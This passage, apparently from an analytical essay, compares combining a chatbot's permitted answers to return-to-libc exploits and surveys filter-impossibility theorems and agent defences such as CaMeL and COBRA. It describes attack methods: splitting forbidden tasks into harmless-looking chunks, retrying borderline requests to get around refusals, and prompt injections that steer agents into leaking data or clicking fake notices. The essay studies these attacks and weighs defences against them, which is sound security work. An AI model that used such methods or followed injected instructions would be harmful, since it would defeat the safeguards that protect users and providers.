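
| Share of questions the host answers | Average leak per question | Questions needed, on average, to get ten answers |
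|---|---|---|
| All | 1 bit | 10 |
| One in 10 | 0.1 bits | 100 |
| One in 100 | 0.01 bits | 1,000 |

The first column also shows what an honest guest gets. Glukhov and colleagues prove that this filter reduces the expected benefit to honest users by exactly the factor t wherever it applies. To keep the total leak to one bit over 100 questions, the host would have to ignore 99 of them. If the number of questions is unlimited, the host must answer none of them to keep the total within bounds.

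Another of their theorems limits how much better a cleverer filter could do. Honest users who want to learn something from the answers can learn at most ε plus an allowance, which is larger when they want something different from the forbidden knowledge or when the answers point towards permitted conclusions. People with legitimate questions close to the forbidden subject therefore lose the most. A guest who asks the host about the weather need not lose anything, as long as the host can be sure that the answer reveals nothing about the number.

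It's hard to be sure of that outside a game. In the game, the host can calculate leaks because the possible secrets and the guest's starting knowledge are both known. A company would have to find the worst case over every question and everything an attacker might already know. Glukhov and colleagues admit this gets harder as the number of interactions grows. Answers can also leak a secret without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who infers a yes-or-no fact in a model's context from its harmless outputs, after studying how a public copy of the same model behaves.

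The 2024 paper also includes an experiment. A small model split multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry into parts, put the parts to a larger model behind a filter, and used the replies to choose an answer. This method leaked more information than PAIR, a well-known automated jailbreak, in all four comparisons, although one difference was not statistically significant. It also triggered the filter less often. So leakage through permitted answers happens with real models. But a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, as the number game does, and someone trying to learn a dangerous procedure has no such list.

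### Filters that are weaker than the model

The other main group of theorems concerns single requests. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether an external filter with less computing power than the model can always recognise a harmful request or answer. They revised it for a conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

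Most of their results assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, however many machines work on them at once. Cryptographers have proposed several, each of which relies on some other problem being hard. A filter without enough computation to solve such a puzzle is like an inspector who has one minute to check a parcel that takes an hour to unwrap.

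The theorem for input filters applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests. For each such source, there is a model and a source of harmful requests to it that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. Unlike the argument about private codes, this theorem doesn't require the user and the model to share a secret. The 2025 version also has theorems for a model that cooperates with the attacker. In that case even a filter with much more computing power can fail, and the proofs need weaker cryptographic assumptions.

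The theorem about output filters holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For any model, there is another of similar speed whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's harmless outputs. The result depends on a kind of harm that shows only later, after more computation than the filter can do. Ball and colleagues point out that the filter would be trivial to build if harm were easy to recognise from the text. Another theorem extends the limits to filters that rewrite requests instead of blocking them, provided that a watermark (a hidden mark in generated text) can survive the rewriting.

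These filters fail because harmful content gets past them in disguise, which is closer to code injection than to return-to-libc. The theorem about input filters might not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, but such a filter still would not stop a user from combining permitted answers outside the system.

Ball and colleagues grant that the model in their proof may seem contrived. In the 2026 version, they reply that an outside filter without access to a model's internals ought to work for every model, so one exception is enough to make their case. This is a good reply to a regulator who wants a universal filter, but a weaker one to a company that only has to protect a model it built itself.

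Ball and colleagues also conclude that developers must devote at least as much to safety as to capability. The theorems support this for anyone who wants a guarantee, but they don't show that a filter using less compute than the model is useless. Anthropic's first classifiers stopped most of the attacks in one large test while using a fraction of the model's compute, which is consistent with the theorems.

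### How far the proofs reach

All these results concern the worst case. They show that no filter of this kind can be perfect, but they apply equally to a filter that fails once in a billion requests and one that fails every other time. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that someone has to search for the hard cases.

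Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, has proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile prompt. The prompts that work may be hard to find, and according to NIST's June 2026 announcement, the proof provides no method for finding them. He advises continuing to search for weaknesses and fix them until finding a new one takes more resources than attackers have.

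In *Position*, the conference version of the 2023 paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) similarly concede that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably, so a filter that can verify everything may be unnecessary. They are more worried about combinations of permitted answers, which they think attackers could use reliably, but they say the risk needs assessing case by case. The general argument about permitted answers doesn't identify which ones would combine into any particular forbidden result, whereas Shacham could support the claim of arbitrary computation with a set of working gadgets from a real library.

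The number game is also easier for the attacker than most real situations, because the guest knows every possible secret, can see which questions will halve the range, and can trust the replies. If the host makes just one mistake, wrongly answering no when first asked whether the number is above 512, the guest searches the lower half and hears a truthful yes to each of the nine remaining questions. The guest ends up certain that the number is 512, because nothing in those nine answers reveals the mistake.

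## The view that a model is too unlike a program for the comparison to hold

A library function does what its code specifies every time it is called, while a language model can be wrong, refuse, or answer the same question differently the next day. Someone who combines a model's answers can therefore end up certain of a wrong result, a problem that return-to-libc attackers rarely had. Critics of the comparison can point to six differences of this kind, though some of them turn out to help the attacker.

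### Asking instead of breaking in

Return-to-libc needs a bug that gives the attacker control, while a chatbot's user only makes requests, and the model can refuse any of them. On this view, the user is just a customer using a product, so there is no attack.

The best reply is that an exploit does not have to seize control of the program. In the 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the security researcher Dullien defines exploits broadly enough to include attacks in which the program never leaves its normal path.

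Dullien starts from the machine the developer wanted, described as a set of possible situations, or states, and rules for how each input moves the machine from one state to the next. By definition, this intended machine has no bugs. The developer has to write a program that imitates it on a general-purpose computer, and many of the computer's states correspond to nothing in the intended machine. Some of these are brief steps on the way to a proper state, and Dullien calls the rest weird states. A program that enters a weird state usually keeps running, applying its ordinary rules to memory they weren't designed for. Whoever supplies the input is then programming a new machine, a weird machine, whose instructions are the program's reactions to that input. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for a weird machine that violates a security property of the intended one. *What are Weird Machines?*,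 a Dartmouth web page on this research, traces the name to a 2009 talk.

The paper's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a password, and releases a secret only to someone who sends its password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so the security property is that after n attempts, an attacker's chance of having obtained somebody else's secret is

P ≤ n / 2³²

which is no better than guessing. Dullien writes two programs for this server. One keeps the secrets in a plain table, and the other keeps them in a linked list, where each entry records the position of the next. The attacker may flip a single bit of memory. In the linked list, a well-chosen flip makes the program treat the middle of one entry as the start of another, and a few ordinary requests later it outputs the secret. In the table, the flip gains the attacker nothing significant. Dullien proves that someone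 who couldn't flip bits could get the same outputs with at most 10,000 extra requests.

Both programs have perfect control-flow integrity (CFI), meaning that they follow only paths their authors fixed in advance, but one of them is still exploitable.

So an attacker doesn't need to control the program's path but does still need a weird state, which gives the objection back some of its force. Dullien remarks that anyone who sends input to a program is in a sense programming it, and that this is unremarkable while the program stays in its intended states. The pupil who gets an outline, some sample paragraphs and a set of corrections has received only what the school's rules allow. If the tutor's intended machine judges requests one at a time, it never prevented pupils from getting an essay out of it, so the pupil has broken no security property and the tutor is working as designed, though the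 design is poor. If the intended machine includes a rule about whole sessions, the pupil's success shows that the real tutor has departed from it.

The model's freedom to decline matters less than it seems to because, by assumption, no single request gives it a reason to refuse. A user who is refused can also rephrase and try again, whereas a wrong address in a 1997 return-to-libc attack could crash the target and end the attack.

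### Whether a model has an intended machine

Nobody draws a state diagram for a language model, and its internal numbers come from training rather than a design. The nearest thing to an intended machine is the set of rules that some companies publish for their models' behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and hopes it will help people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Dullien needs the intended machine for the same purpose, since nobody can define a flaw without some idea of what a flawless version would do.

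Published rules do cover combinations of permitted behaviours, though loosely. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which is separate from the list of content classes behind its classifiers, Anthropic sets out how it wants its model to behave. The company asks Claude to treat its responses as policies towards everyone who might send the same message, partly because this can help when users split a harmful task into "more innocuous-seeming chunks". OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, highlights a new note that the model should not get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This would presumably cover an agent that hands a forbidden job to other agents in pieces. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm, under the revised Spec, includes accounting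 for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Under rules like these, a model that helps to build a forbidden result in one conversation has departed from its intended behaviour if it could have foreseen the result, even though each piece was acceptable.

A model's rules often don't determine what it should do. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two reasonable principles against each other. More than 70,000 of these produced widely different behaviour across twelve leading models. The researchers also had three models judge whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they interpreted the same principle differently. On the requests that divided OpenAI's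 models most, the judges' majority found fault with all five replies in 5.1% of cases, compared with 1.1% for requests drawn at random from the whole set. The researchers traced some of these cases to principles that contradict each other.

The requests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary use would look better than these results, and OpenAI has since rewritten the Model Spec. But two people with the specification of Dullien's server would never disagree about whether it should have released a secret, and the rewrite probably hasn't brought the Spec closer to that clarity. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. That is a sensible aim for an assistant, but it isn't a rule for moving from one state to another. OpenAI also usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects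 within about three months, so some of the gap between the Spec and how its models behave is deliberate.

Published rules therefore work better as a list of security properties than as a machine. They settle the clear cases. When an agent goes against its owner's wishes by following a stranger's instructions hidden in a web page, anyone would agree that it has departed from its intended behaviour. The rules are less clear about whether anything has malfunctioned when a pupil spreads the questions over three evenings and two tutors, and people can reasonably disagree about it.

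### Answers that vary

Gadgets are useful because they do the same thing each time they run. A model writes its answer a piece at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Each choice also depends on all the text before it, so the same question can get a different answer later in a conversation.

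Even a model's refusals can vary when the same request is repeated. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Most requests got the same verdict every time, but between 18% and 28%, depending on the model, were sometimes refused and sometimes answered in part or in full. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, which suggests that responses vary mainly where the rule is unclear. Some variation remained at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Larsen attributes this to small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic and to errors by the model that labelled the replies.

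A long chain is likely to fail if its steps are even slightly unreliable. Roemer and colleagues' sorting demonstration ran 381 instruction sequences. If each step in a chain of that length worked 99% of the time, the whole chain would finish about 2% of the time.

But this assumes that the attacker can't correct errors along the way. Someone who can recognise each failure and repeat the request would need only about 385 requests on average. Someone can find a program's faults by running it, but a pupil who doesn't know the subject may copy a wrong date into an essay and never find out. Variation therefore protects best against people who know too little to detect the errors.

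Variation can also help the attacker. If a model refuses a borderline request nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one answer. Providers can reduce this variation. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that selects certain requests and always chooses the most likely next token when answering them, so repeating a refused request produces the same refusal.

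Software defenders have also relied on randomness, for instance by making memory addresses unpredictable. Dullien doubts that more randomness helps much against someone who attacks the same target repeatedly, especially if the attacker can read the relevant parts of memory. Similarly, a chatbot's user can read every answer.

The influence of earlier text is harder to dismiss, because one careless remark can make a model more guarded for the rest of a conversation. The user can start a new conversation, but that works less well if the service stores memories about its users. According to Newsroom America, the revised Model Spec explains how the model should use memories to understand what people intend.

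### Inferring the purpose

Unlike a processor, a model can sometimes work out what a sequence of steps is for. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife. Claude should explain how, but should refuse if the user adds that the knife is for killing somebody. It may then stay wary even if the user claims to have been joking.

But people who split up a task don't normally say what it is for. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's intent or how they will use an answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify what people claim about themselves.

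Guessing intent from a single request is unreliable when few senders are attackers. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and others are harmless enough to help with even if most senders mean badly. Recombination draws on requests between these extremes. Suppose that one sender in 1,000 is assembling something forbidden, and that a suspicious phrase appears in 90% of such senders' requests and 1% of everyone else's. Only about one in twelve requests containing the phrase would then come from an attacker. A model that refused them all would turn away about eleven honest people for each attacker it stopped, and the attacker could reword the request.

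The wording of a request has already proved a poor guide to whether a model should answer it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that was phrased slightly more bluntly. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that taught the model to judge the intent a prompt implies. An attacker who has broken a goal into neutral technical questions is already using the kind of wording that such a model is more likely to answer.

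A series of related requests reveals more than any single request, so this advantage should grow as a conversation gets longer. Only experiments can show how often a model notices a split task.

### Behaviours that nobody can list

Shacham could scan a copy of libc for useful sequences because a library is a file of fixed length. Nobody can scan a model for its behaviours in this way. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible requests just ten tokens long, and the only general way to learn how the model responds to one is to run the model on it. An attacker therefore can't compile a complete catalogue of parts or be sure in advance that the necessary ones exist.

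An attacker doesn't need a complete catalogue, however, and can ask the model in plain English for whatever part comes next. ROP attackers couldn't ask a program for the parts they needed. Dullien notes that a weird machine's instructions are often extremely unwieldy and that attackers have to work out for themselves what each one does.

The defender, rather than the attacker, needs a list of the weird states. Dullien could prove the table version of the server safe because a flipped bit can change it in only five ways, two of which lead to weird states, both harmless. The linked-list version is only slightly more complicated, yet it is unsafe. For real software, Dullien thinks it is very difficult even to count the weird states, and recalls several bugs that much of the profession wrongly judged impossible to exploit. A model's possible behaviours are even harder to list. OpenAI accepts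 that training can never cover all of them, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

Agents are a partial exception. Their owners can list the tools, as Kothamasu and colleagues did, though hardly every combination of them.

The lack of a list also affects what would count as evidence. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, the slides of an earlier talk, Dullien (2016) objects to demonstrating an attack's power by proving that it can carry out any computation. A program might allow any computation by design without revealing any secrets, so the proper test is whether the attack violates a security property. By that standard, a demonstration that permitted answers rebuilt one particular refused result would be stronger evidence than Lewandowski and colleagues' proof about computation.

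### A target that the provider can change

Solar Designer's attack kept working on each vulnerable machine until somebody installed a fix there. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain the model, replace a classifier or rewrite the policy behind them for all its users at once, so a series of requests that works one day may fail the next.

OpenAI's safe completions, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, show how far such a change can go. The company's earlier models had learned a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Yuan and colleagues trained the new one to attend to the safety of its answer instead. From examples, the model first learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out working details, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives. It then practises on safety-related prompts while other models score each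 reply from 0 to 1, once for safety (s) and once for helpfulness (h). The reward is

r = h × s

The reward is a helpfulness score, h, multiplied by a safety score, s. A thorough answer that seriously violates the policy has s = 0 and gets no reward. A curt refusal is safe but gets little because it barely helps. A general answer with h = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.7, more than the 0.5 for a detailed but borderline answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing, which used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions and now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm.

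Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic. The reasoning version of GPT-5, which was trained this way, gave safe replies more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points where the user's intent was unclear and by 10 where it was malicious. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained a pair that differed only in the method of safety training. In that pair, safe-completion training improved safety where intent was unclear and left it about the same elsewhere. Human reviewers found the new method's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old method's in 30%.

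The remaining failures were also milder. An automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies to prompts about dangerous biology as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe but informative replies, although its own method keeps the same boundary for refusals and tries to make the model's replies to requests beyond it more constructive.

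Safe completions give users fewer detailed parts to recombine, but a user who would once have been refused outright may now receive a general overview. Both of Yuan and colleagues' scores depend on a single prompt and the final reply to it, so their results don't show whether a collection of the new replies is more or less useful to someone assembling them than a collection of the old ones.

A change of model also undoes less than a software patch does. Patching a program stops the attacker's chain from running, but retraining a model doesn't remove the answers a user has already saved. A provider also can't alter copies of a model that people have downloaded, such as the open models in Larsen's tests. Dullien warns that attackers may have to work around a defence against one particular technique only once, because they can reuse the workaround. With a chatbot, the workaround might be a differently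 worded question. Retraining can even create openings, because it sometimes teaches behaviour that the rules don't intend, as OpenAI admits.

### Results that come together elsewhere

In return-to-libc, the target program itself starts the shell, but when a person collects permitted answers and combines them, no part of the AI system does anything forbidden. One can argue that the provider is then not responsible for the result. Anthropic's constitution gives this argument some support by treating direct harm as generally worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to a person who later breaks in. The constitution also states that Claude is not the last line of defence.

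This view is correct about mechanism, and that is where the comparison fails most clearly, but the result still matters. Companies block certain answers because of what people might do with them, so a user who gets the same result another way has defeated the purpose of the filter, whoever did the last step. Anthropic asks Claude not to help people who are seeking to do harm, and OpenAI's test of whether a reply lowers the barrier to harm is about what the user can do afterwards.

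Dullien's account can accommodate this. The password server's security property covers the whole series of attempts, because it limits the attacker's chance of success according to n, the total number of attempts. A provider could likewise adopt a property that covers everything a user has received, for instance that no set of answers to one user should contain the substance of a refused one. This property would be hard to state precisely and harder to enforce, because a person collecting answers can use several accounts, several companies' models and a library, whereas every guess at a password has to go to the one server that holds the secret.

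An agent that acts through tools does carry out the last step itself, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

### Which side the differences help

Two of the differences between a model and a program help the defender. A model can infer the purpose of a sequence that a processor would simply run, and a provider can change the model for every user overnight. Both advantages are greatest when one defender handles all the pieces, as with an agent or a long conversation, and they shrink as the attacker spreads the requests out. Taken together, the differences therefore do not show that the defender has the upper hand.

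Recombining a chatbot's answers is easier in three respects than return-to-libc was in 1997, even though the two have little in common mechanically. An attacker needs only an account to begin, not a bug. Nobody can list all of a model's behaviours, so nobody can rule out a dangerous combination as Dullien did for the table of passwords. And the attacker can carry out the last step on a computer where the provider has no filter.

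Variation in a model's answers mostly makes the outcome harder to predict. This variation hurts an attacker who needs many correct answers and can't check them, but helps one who needs only one lucky reply to a borderline request.

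## The view that defence should restrict how parts may be combined

When every part is harmless and the attacker can keep asking, a defender gains little by inspecting the parts more closely. The defender can instead leave the parts as they are and restrict how they are combined. Researchers proposed this for ordinary software in 2005, after attackers had used return-to-libc to bypass non-executable memory, and others have recently built AI agents on the same principle.

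Supporters of this approach cite the history of databases. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that databases could once treat a visitor's text as commands, much as language models do now. Programmers solved the problem by fixing the form of each query before adding the visitor's text, so that the text could no longer act as a command. Better recognition of hostile text had not solved it, which the paper summarises as "detection lost and structure won". The paper also cites tests in which hidden instructions were used to attack Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, while it worked as a coding agent. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred.

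### Fixing the paths in advance

A program's code determines, before it runs, which functions can call which and where each can return. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) introduced a defence of the same name (CFI), which confines a program to those paths.

Before the program runs, a tool analyses it and maps every jump it may make. This map is called the control-flow graph. Most jumps always lead to the same place, so the tool can check them just once. The others depend on an address that the program finds only while it is running. These include every function return, because the processor reads the return address from the stack, where an overflow can change it.

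For these jumps, the tool writes an identifying number into the program at each permitted destination. Before each jump, it inserts a few instructions that check the destination for the right number. If the number is missing or wrong, the program stops. A return-to-libc attack fails this check because a function may return only to a point just after a call, and the attacker's address leads to the start of a library function.

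The numbers alone still leave an attacker some freedom. Suppose an invoice function and a receipt function both call a function that adds up totals. The totals function may return to either, so both return points have the same number, and an attacker could send it to the receipt function when the invoice function had called it. Abadi and colleagues prevented this with a shadow stack, a second copy of the return addresses in memory that only the code for calls and returns can change. The program returns to the address in the copy, so overwriting the ordinary stack no longer redirects it.

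CFI holds even if the attacker can change any of the program's ordinary data at any moment, and Abadi and colleagues proved this for a simplified processor. They assumed that the attacker can't alter code or run data as code, because otherwise the attacker could delete the checks or forge a destination with the right number. CFI therefore depends on W^X.

Abadi and colleagues examined several well-known attacks by hand and concluded CFI would have stopped all but the Nimda worm and a few similar attacks. Nimda and those similar attacks exploited careless handling of text to make programs start a shell by a route the programs already contained. On a standard set of test programs, the checks increased running time by 16% on average, or 21% with the shadow stack.

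### Attacks that keep to the allowed paths

Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that CFI does not stop an attack that stays within the graph. In 2016, *Data-Oriented Programming*, by Hu, Shinde and colleagues, showed that such attacks could do more than people had thought, much as Shacham had done for return-to-libc. Until then, an attacker could change a few stored values, such as the number that determines whose permissions a file server uses, but it seemed hard to make the program do much else.

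In the attack Hu and colleagues describe, the attacker uses a bug to overwrite data, without changing any return address. The program's ordinary instructions then work on values the attacker has chosen. For example, an instruction that adds two stored numbers becomes a building block, or "data-oriented gadget", if the attacker can decide which two numbers it adds. To run many gadgets, the attacker needs a loop that takes in new data on every pass and repeats for as long as the attacker likes. Hu and colleagues call this loop a "gadget dispatcher".

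In their illustration, a server has a loop that receives messages and keeps a running total of their size. An attacker can send messages that make the same loop go through an unrelated list elsewhere in memory and add a number to every entry. The server makes only jumps that its control-flow graph allows, so CFI does not stop the attack.

Hu and colleagues searched nine real programs and found 7,518 data-oriented gadgets and 5,052 dispatchers. An attacker could reach 1,273 of the gadgets through publicly known bugs. Eight of the programs had gadgets able to simulate arbitrary computation, and the team confirmed that an attacker could assemble such a computation in two of them.

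The drop from eight to two shows that having the parts is easier than joining them. The number of possible chains was too large to search, so the team built its three complete attacks partly by hand and intuition. Data-oriented gadgets are also harder to use than ROP gadgets. They must lie on a path the program actually takes, and an attacker can't create new ones by starting midway through an instruction. CFI made attacks more difficult, but it controls only the order of the steps, and an attacker who controls the values passing through them may not need to change the order.

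### Taking the plan from the user's request

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. CaMeL divides an agent's work between two models. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the task involves text that an outsider could have written, the interpreter gives that text to the second model, which is quarantined and has no tools. The interpreter stores this model's answer without showing it to the planner.

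Suppose a user asks an agent to find the date of a party in an email and put it in the calendar. The planner writes steps to fetch the email, extract the date and create the calendar entry. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, it may well mislead the quarantined model, but the plan has no step that forwards anything. The email's author can at most cause a wrong calendar entry.

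In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) make the link to software explicit. They define CFI for agents as keeping to a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Hostile data may influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a branch.

The wrong calendar entry shows that the lesson of data-oriented programming applies here too. CaMeL therefore attaches a tag to every value that records where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. In the case of the office agent that gave away a surprise party, a policy can stop the message to everyone if the calendar entry's tag excludes the colleague and stays with the summary when the agent saves it to the shared folder. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalises this kind of protection in a theory where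 changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted.

Narisetty and colleagues give CaMeL's reported results on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted instructions. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the planted-instruction attacks it was designed to resist succeeded. CaMeL's designers also found that it can leak information indirectly, for example through whether an error occurs.

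The design suits some tasks poorly because the right action depends on the untrusted text. For example, a user might ask an agent to read an email and accept the meeting if the email is a meeting request. CaMeL can prompt the user to approve such an action, but people who get many such prompts tend to stop reading them.

### Several agents, and plans with many branches

Protecting each agent doesn't necessarily protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by its own CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages and the third directed the other two. They planted an instruction in the data and asked the agents to send a summary of the database to a colleague. The database agent and the directing agent both kept to their plans. But the directing agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming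 from its user. The messaging agent's planner therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that sent the data to an outsider.

Spera's result that capabilities which are safe alone may be unsafe together thus applies to defences too. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that almost any hierarchy of such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving planner reads only the instructions. Across five models, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Separate protection therefore removed nearly all of the risk on this test, though it offered no guarantee. The new design made the agents less useful, but only modestly so for the strongest models.

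Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are a harder case, because the planner can't know in advance what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possibilities. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Agents built this way kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks.

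Every extra branch is another path that an attacker may use. Foerster and colleagues describe branch steering, in which a web page misleads the agent about what is on the screen so that it takes the branch the attacker prefers. For instance, if the plan tells the agent to click to dismiss cookie notices, an advertisement can imitate one. The page contains no hidden instruction and the agent never leaves its plan, which makes branch steering the closest counterpart to data-oriented programming among attacks on agents.

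CaMeL's policies don't help much, because the same click might close a notice or confirm a payment. In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues therefore expected that any defence would have to be probabilistic. By October, Foerster and several of the same colleagues had found a firmer one, described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026). Their system, COBRA, checks the message that a click sends over the network, where the click's effect is easier to identify. Before the agent sees any page, COBRA sets limits for each branch, such as which sites it may contact and, where a site has an approved description, which values it may send.

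Zingrillo and colleagues also built a benchmark of 101 tasks. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent, 89.5% against an agent that only planned ahead, and never against COBRA. The 89.5% is the more informative result because it shows how little protection a fixed plan may give against an attacker who uses only what the plan allows. COBRA's zero is harder to interpret. An attack counted as successful only if it broke the limits in force, so the test couldn't reveal limits that were too loose. COBRA kept 97% of the usefulness of the agent that planned ahead, and the missing 3% is in addition to any loss from planning ahead itself.

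### Checking the prompt, the action and the intention

Three other proposals from 2026 apply the idea of integrity at different points. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the text that reaches the model. Its program labels each piece of a prompt by source and ranks the sources, with the system's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, then retrieved documents. It blocks or cleans up a request if a lower-ranking piece would override a higher-ranking one. On the paper's own set of 150 samples, the program caught all 100 attacks, let through all 50 harmless requests, and typically took 0.04 milliseconds.

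This program searches for telltale phrases and, despite its name, has no map of permitted paths. Alam and colleagues say it isn't meant to detect attacks spread over several turns or to recognise jailbreaks by their meaning. It would find nothing in requests that are each permitted.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, moves the check to the last moment before an action takes effect. For example, an agent may learn from the log of a failed software test which file contains the fault, but text in the log should not be able to determine which tool the agent uses next or mark a change as approved. Santos-Grueiro's system requires separate authority for the sensitive details of an action, for its exact effect, and for carrying it out, and ties all three to a single record of that action. An approval for one action therefore can't be combined with details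 from another, which directly blocks one kind of recombination.

In 400 trials with coding agents, no unauthorised action got through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the system couldn't interpret the agent's output and 61 because the agent wasn't authorised to cause the effect it proposed. In the remaining 35, the agent's actions were authorised but didn't complete the task. The system doesn't judge whether an authorised effect is a good idea.

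Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, ask what a complete guarantee would have to include. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that turns what a programmer writes into machine code and must preserve its meaning on the way. An agent should likewise preserve its user's intention. They break this down into four properties:

- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from the real user.
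- **Data flow integrity:** information goes only where its origin permits.
- **Tool integrity:** each tool does only what its description says.
- **Judgment integrity:** irrelevant text in the data doesn't sway the agent's decisions.

Qu and colleagues write the last property as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where q is the user's request, d is the data and δ is an addition that should not matter. For example, an agent reviewing a scientific paper should reach the same verdict if someone inserts a sentence praising the paper. They rate CaMeL as fully enforcing the first two properties but neither of the others, and found no system that covers all four. They argue for what defences should aim for and do not present a new system.

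### What happened when the attacker adapted

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, and similar results have been misleading before. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of twelve earlier defences against attackers who knew how the defences worked. Many of the defences had looked almost perfect, but most failed more than 90% of the time in these tests. They relied on a model or classifier to recognise or resist hostile text.

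In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack. Progent checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of rules. Ordinary software applies the rules, but a language model writes and updates them. The attack targeted the model by presenting the malicious step as a routine part of the job.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
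| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks the agent completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one, perhaps because its softer wording was also less persuasive to the agent. Progent withstood the attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The test used a small model and a single style of attack. The team, whose company builds security tools for agents, says the result is consistent with the view that such defences are harder to beat but does not establish it.

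Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could succeed using only actions the agent is already allowed to take. Such an attack would be the closest to return-to-libc. Zingrillo and colleagues' results suggest that the answer depends on how tightly the defender limits each action, since fixing the plan alone stopped only about a tenth of the attacks in their benchmark.

### When the user is the adversary

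All the agent designs that fix a plan or require authority for each action assume an honest user who needs protection from hostile data. That assumption matters more here than any of their test results, because when the user is the one misusing the model, the plan comes from the adversary. Narisetty and colleagues treat the user's direct input as trustworthy, and Santos-Grueiro assumes that the attacker doesn't control the user's objective. COBRA derives its plan and its limits from the user's request.

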